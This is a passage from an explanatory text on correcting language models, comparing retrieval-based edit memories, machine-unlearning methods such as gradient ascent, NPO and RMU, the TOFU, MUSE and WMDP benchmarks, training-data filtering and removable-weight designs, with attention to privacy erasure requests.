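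The usual remedy is to search widely first and then check the result more carefully. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images by retrieving a stored correction and then separately checking whether the question is in scope. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which uses a second model to read the request and each retrieved correction together. On CounterFact, LightEdit gave the new answer to 99.7% of corrected questions and 81.4% of rewordings, and preserved 97.8% of outputs outside the scope. The second check can also make mistakes, but it can examine each candidate closely because there are few of them.

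### A growing memory

The memory grows with the number of corrections. For Llama 3.1 8B, HoReN adds roughly 8 million numbers per 1,000 corrections, about half of them keys. At 50,000 corrections, that is about 5% of the model's size, which is manageable, but with the millions of corrections Minsky had in mind, the memory would be larger than the model. Searching the memory also takes time. With 1,000 corrections, HoReN took 100 milliseconds per request, compared with 30 for AlphaEdit.

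Merging similar corrections helps keep the memory small, as with GRACE's 137 keys. *LadderEdit* (2026) compresses stored corrections and finds that keeping rougher versions of more corrections works better than keeping fewer in full. Mitchell and colleagues suggested periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system, then emptying the memory. This would limit the memory's size, but it would put the corrections into the weights and could bring back the side effects the memory was meant to avoid.

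*ManiEdit* (2026) also argues that relying on an outside store makes a model harder to move between platforms. This objection applies less to SERAC, whose list and classifiers worked almost equally well with several sizes of the same type of model. GRACE's keys are activations from one model, so another model would need new keys.

### Facts that follow from a correction

Many corrections have consequences that the memory does not cover. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same, although it should now be swine flu.

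The MEMOIR study used the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether corrections carry over to related facts. In one example, the correction places the Academy Award for Best Picture in the Wassoulou Empire, a former West African state, and a follow-up question asks which continent the award belongs to. After 100 corrections, MEMOIR scored 0.20 on such questions, WISE 0.10 and GRACE 0.01. AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights, also scored low, at 0.22.

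Storing corrections as text seems to work better, because a model can reason from what it reads. Zhang and Huang tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require several steps. With the relevant corrections in the prompt, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on 91% of reworded questions, up from 17% without them. Choosing between two answers is easier than writing one, and each memory record contained all the corrections its question needed.

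A correction that doesn't spread can be useful for suppression. Blocking Jane Roe's number should not change what the model says about her town, but it should also stop the model from confirming the number when a user suggests it. A key made from the original question may not match that request.

### The original output is still there

Because the weights stay the same, the old output can remain likely when the memory fails to match, and sometimes even when it matches. Jung and colleagues give the example of a correction that changes a person's university from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the University of Michigan. Even with the correction in the prompt, the old university may still be the more likely answer, so LightEdit also makes the first token of that answer less likely.

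As with a filter, anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the memory, and a user who finds a wording that no key covers gets the original answer. If that answer is a wrong fact about a university, the company can add another correction when someone reports it, but a single disclosure of a private telephone number may do harm that a later correction can't undo.

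## Unlearning and the difference between hiding and removing

Unlike filters and separate memories, unlearning is supposed to change the weights that produce Jane Roe's telephone number. But researchers sometimes use the word loosely, so a method called unlearning may only hide what the model learned.

### The strict definition

Yoon and colleagues divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest. They call unlearning exact if it gives the same result as training a new model on the retain set alone. Training is partly random, for instance in the starting weights, so "the same result" means the same probability of ending up with any particular weights.

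Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, either in the weights or in behaviour. One common version chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires for every set of outcomes *S* that

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained}\in S]+\delta$$

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and the retrained model gives a particular answer 10% of the time, the unlearned model has to give it between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time.

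A nearest-neighbour program can meet the exact standard by deleting the stored example. A spam filter that keeps only word counts can meet it by subtracting the deleted email's counts. As Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *MUSE*, researchers have managed exact unlearning only in simple models. In a neural network, every training example changes the same weights, and each change depends on the ones before it, so there is no separate entry to delete. Retraining would work, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request.

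A model can meet the strict standard and still produce output that people don't want. If a second web page also lists Jane Roe's number, a model retrained without the first page may still produce it, and a correctly unlearned model should do the same. A retrained model may also make up a number. Yoon and colleagues accept both consequences because the definition concerns the influence of particular data and doesn't guarantee what the model will output.

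In other cases, suppressing the output is not enough. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, strict unlearning must also remove that improvement, unless a model retrained without them would have it too. A model that only refused to repeat the solutions would keep the improvement.

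### What most methods do instead

According to Yoon and colleagues, most research on "unlearning" in language models does not aim to match a retrained model. Some methods make chosen outputs less likely, and others scramble the activations behind them. Others overwrite facts, as when researchers used ROME on invented authors, or train the model to refuse. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for claims about matching a retrained model, but they would accept broader use with qualifiers if each qualifier came with a definite guarantee.

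Ren and colleagues divide the methods into those meant to remove knowledge and those meant to suppress it, and argue that even the first group mostly suppresses. Part of their evidence is that after a model had "forgotten" some of the invented authors in TOFU, its activations for questions about them formed a separate cluster, far from those for authors it still knew. Activations for authors it had never seen stayed close to those for authors it knew. A model that had really lost the information should have treated forgotten authors like unfamiliar ones. When a question about a forgotten author appeared next to an ordinary question, the model often failed to answer the ordinary one too.

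These results suggest that training had built something like an early censor into the weights. The model detected the forbidden subject and then responded as if the knowledge were absent. Unlike the censors in the previous section, it had no separate switch, and it disrupted the processing of the rest of the prompt.

No theory yet guarantees removal from a large language model, and Ren and colleagues accept suppression where a product needs no more. One can agree with them and still support stricter terms. A company may have good reasons to choose suppression, but someone who asked it to delete their data should know whether the data was removed or only suppressed.

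### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, the oldest of the common methods, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training raises the probability of each text, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\log p(y\mid x)$$

where *y* is the answer to forget and *x* is the question. It is the crude counterpart of unlikelihood training, and its loss has no lower limit. If a word has probability *p*, gradient ascent pushes its score down with a force proportional to 1 − *p*. The force is therefore weakest when the word is likely and strongest once the word has practically disappeared. The table compares it with unlikelihood training and with negative preference optimisation, for a word that had a probability of 0.9 at the start.

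| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation (β = 1) | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the unwanted text without limit, so the damage spreads through the shared weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget two of TOFU's 200 authors, it came closest to a model retrained without them at the sixth update, then quickly moved away. Collapsed models wrote gibberish, while a retrained model would have written fluent but wrong answers. A developer could in principle stop at the closest point, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it came.

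The usual remedy adds a second term:

$$L=L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain term either continues ordinary training on the retain set or penalises changes in the model's predictions there. It slows the damage but doesn't remove the cause, which is that the forget term can grow without limit.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues started from preference training, kept the bad replies and dropped the good ones. If $p_0$ is the probability that the original model gave to an answer, the new loss is

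$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This can never fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the previous method multiplied by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

The weight *w* starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely, at a rate set by β. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the weight falls slowly for a single word but much faster for a whole answer. For a 20-token answer, *w* is 0.4 once each token is half as likely as before, and about 0.02 once each is a tenth as likely.

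Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while the new method moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. With a retain term, the new method was the only one they tested that forgot 20 of the 200 authors convincingly while preserving most of the model's usefulness. After they adjusted the balance between the forgetting and retain terms, it could forget 180.

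The method still gives the model no target answer, and without a retain term the model can also collapse, though later.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations. Let *h*(*x*) be the vector that a chosen layer produces for a text *x*, and $h_0(x)$ the vector from the original model. RMU trains a few layers to minimise

$$\|h(x_f)-cu\|^2+\alpha\,\|h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

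where $x_f$ comes from the forget set, $x_r$ comes from the retain set, *u* is a fixed random vector of length one and *c* sets the length of the target. The first term drags the activations for dangerous subjects towards a meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with. The second holds the activations for other subjects in place.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU. The first version of the method used a more meaningful target, the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and those for "You are an expert at" it. In both versions the loss cannot fall below zero, so neither tends to diverge as gradient ascent does.

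The main failure is damage to knowledge close to the forbidden subject. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because the method worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set. A closely related retain set could reteach the model what it was meant to forget. But Wikipedia text does little to protect neighbouring subjects, and the method's first version also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. RMU later showed the same weakness in the comparison with filters.

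Activation vectors grow longer in the deeper layers, so forcing them all towards a target of the same short length also makes training unstable. Ren and colleagues describe a variant that scales the target to the length of the original vector, which lets the method work in any layer. Even when RMU works perfectly, it does not imitate a retrained model, whose activations for an unfamiliar subject would not all point in one random direction.

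### What the tests measure

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU* around the strict definition. They fine-tuned a model on all 200 invented authors and other models on the retain set only, which was cheap because the data set is small. For each question the test calculates a truth ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded right answer}}$$

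*R* is the average probability a model gives the wrong answers divided by the probability it gives the right one, with both adjusted for length. If a model gives the right answer 0.4 and the wrong ones an average of 0.1, *R* is 0.25, which suggests that it has learned the answer. A model that was never trained on text about the author might give 0.1 to each, so *R* would be 1. The test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the retrained one. "Forget quality" is the *p*-value of that comparison, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success.

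A high *p*-value only means that the test found no clear difference. The smallest task, forgetting two authors, has only 40 questions, so the two cumulative distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points without the test detecting it. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points. This is probably part of why methods look better when there is less to forget. As the experiment with ROME showed, a badly damaged model can also pass, so the *p*-value means little without the separate score for usefulness.

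MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks six things: whether the model recites the text, whether it answers questions about it, whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data, how useful the model remains, how well the method handles larger requests, and how well it handles repeated ones. The table gives the results for news. A privacy score near zero matches the retrained model. A strongly negative score means that the articles are still recognizable as training data, while a strongly positive one means that they look suspiciously unlike it.

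| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers about forgotten articles | Privacy score | Answers about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on retained articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
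| NPO with a penalty on changed predictions | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The retrained model's row is the most informative. That model scored well above zero on the forgotten articles because a fluent model can guess part of a news story, so a score of zero is a sign of damage. Gradient ascent came closest to the right privacy score, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything. Lee and colleagues planned to stop each method once its usefulness fell below the retrained model's, but they checked only after each pass through the data. By the time a check showed the drop, the models produced by these two methods had lost all their usefulness.

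Negative preference optimisation did much worse here than on TOFU, even with a retain term. The retain sets may explain the difference. TOFU's questions about retained authors have almost the same wording as those about forgotten ones, and Ren and colleagues report that such similarity limits the loss of usefulness. A company that receives a deletion request can seldom count on having such a similar set.

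Under European law, a company has about a month to respond to each deletion request, so it cannot collect requests for a year and retrain once. When Lee and colleagues made four requests in a row, the models tended to become less useful each time.

WMDP tests weapons-related knowledge, but it provides no list of training documents to forget and no retrained model for comparison. A method succeeds if it brings the score down towards 25%, the level of guessing, without lowering scores on general tests. The first release had 4,157 questions, while *TULIP* (2026) uses 3,668, more than half of them about cybersecurity. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge.

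| Test | What the model should forget | Compares with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Yes, for forget quality |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | Yes, most directly for privacy |
| WMDP | A field of dangerous knowledge | No |

WMDP therefore tests whether a capability is suppressed, which is sensible when the aim is to prevent attacks. TOFU can test strict unlearning, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies left out its retrained model and only counted wrong answers.

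### Filtering the training data

Knowledge that developers suppress after training often returns with little further training, so some researchers instead try to keep the model from learning it at all.

The simplest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to delete documents on the subject before training. With perfect labels, this would produce exactly the model that strict unlearning tries to imitate. Labels are never perfect, because developers have to sort enormous collections with classifiers that need little compute. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Using it meant deleting over 8% of the training data. If the same error rate held for everything deleted, at least 4% of all the data was harmless text removed by mistake.

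These are the same two errors as in any other block, but they are harder to correct. A developer can loosen an output filter in an afternoon, whereas restoring deleted documents requires retraining the model. Filtering training data is also poorly suited to suppressing a single bad output. It can keep out a field such as virology, but nobody could have known before training that Jane Roe would object to one web page.

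### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. They used a classifier to rank the documents in a large collection of web text by medical content, then removed the top fifth, measured in tokens. While pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 training steps.

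Gradient ascent works surprisingly well here given how it behaves after training, probably because the 50 ordinary steps after each backward one repair most of the damage to other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi tried six gentler losses on a small model, and none gave a better balance. Training programs adjust each update using a running history of earlier ones, and they had to keep a separate history for each kind of step. When both kinds shared a history in one small model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

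Glarou and Jaggi measured how durable each correction was by counting the tokens of medical text a model needed in later training to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows the results for models with about one billion weights. The changes in loss are relative to the model trained on everything and were measured before the later training. Higher loss is worse.

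| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Filtering single tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

DETER barely reduced performance on general text. It did reduce performance in biology, but three quarters of that loss came from the filtering, and RMU and token filtering both did more harm there. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion. Glarou and Jaggi used a milder setting for the largest model, so the last step in that trend is not an exact comparison.

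The absolute numbers are much less impressive. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens, and every method eventually reached the unfiltered level. On medical exam questions, token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of the later training. The largest model was also far smaller than commercial models, and results for medical knowledge may not hold for knowledge of weapons.

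DETER also complicates the contrast between hiding and removing. The filtered model better meets the strict definition of unlearning because it never saw the deleted documents. DETER makes the model worse at medicine than never seeing them would. This is a form of suppression, yet it lasted longer than removal did. A developer worried about weapons should care mainly about how hard the lost knowledge is to regain, which is a separate question from whether the model matches a retrained one.

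### Knowledge in removable weights

A different approach is to let the model learn the material, but in a part that developers can cut out afterwards. Shilov and colleagues set aside a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer for the subject to be removed, and treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
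- Text with no clear label can change all the weights.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The third rule makes the method tolerant of labelling errors because, once the reserved weights predict the subject well, an unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights and barely changes the others. In tests on small models, the amount that leaked into the other weights fell as model size increased.

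Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to its original level took 92 million tokens, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and only 13 million after RMU.

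RMU looks much weaker than filtering here, while in Glarou and Jaggi's table it looks slightly stronger. The two results probably don't conflict. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so it could only add to the effect of filtering. Shilov and colleagues appear to have applied it to a model that had learned biology in full.

Two papers use removable parts to serve different users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add modules to a network during pretraining and train each to specialise in one subject. Switching a module off gives roughly the model that filtering would have produced. They tested this on networks with up to 5 billion weights, and one training run replaced the five otherwise needed for five sets of permitted subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts with a mixture-of-experts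 model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks called experts. It moves hazardous knowledge into certain experts and removes those experts from the public version. Authorised users, such as virologists, get the full model.

These methods give a network a known place where a kind of output comes from, which networks normally lack. This makes the network more like the nearest-neighbour program, whose owner can find and delete an entry. But developers have to choose the subjects before training, so the methods cannot help with an error that nobody foresaw.

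### When hiding is enough

A company that runs a model on its own computers can often rely on hiding knowledge instead of removing it. Users see only what the service returns, and the company can combine a filter with refusals and add a correction when one fails. If a chatbot must not explain how to make a weapon, it makes little difference to the public whether the knowledge is removed or hidden, as long as it stays hidden. Ren and colleagues found no commercial product in 2025 that openly offered unlearning, which suggests that companies were getting by with other methods.

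Hiding personal data is a weaker response than removing it when someone makes a request under privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for example when a company processed it unlawfully or when they withdraw consent. Ren and colleagues cite no ruling that settles how the duty to erase applies to a model's weights.

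Suppression can even harm the person it is meant to protect. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record helped train a diagnostic model. If the model's behaviour shows that the record was in the training data, it links the patient to the disease even if it reveals none of the record's contents. A conspicuous gap in the model's output can show this as easily as a leak. Minsky's remedy has a related drawback, since a censor has to store what it suppresses. A filter that searches replies for Jane Roe's number needs the number in some form, so a company required to erase it would be keeping another copy.

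To help Jane Roe most, the company could block the number at once, delete the web page from its training data and train its next model on the remaining data. The block would protect her during the months before the new model is ready, and it would remain useful afterwards if the number also appears on a page that nobody found.

A model whose weights will be published needs the most durable correction available, because once people have downloaded it, its developer cannot recall it to fix a mistake, and anyone can train it further. Filtering, DETER and removable weights all make the lost knowledge harder to regain, but none of the experiments shows that they would stop a determined group with suitable data. If the knowledge could help someone kill many people, it is safer to keep the weights private, or to publish only a model that would do little harm even with the knowledge restored.
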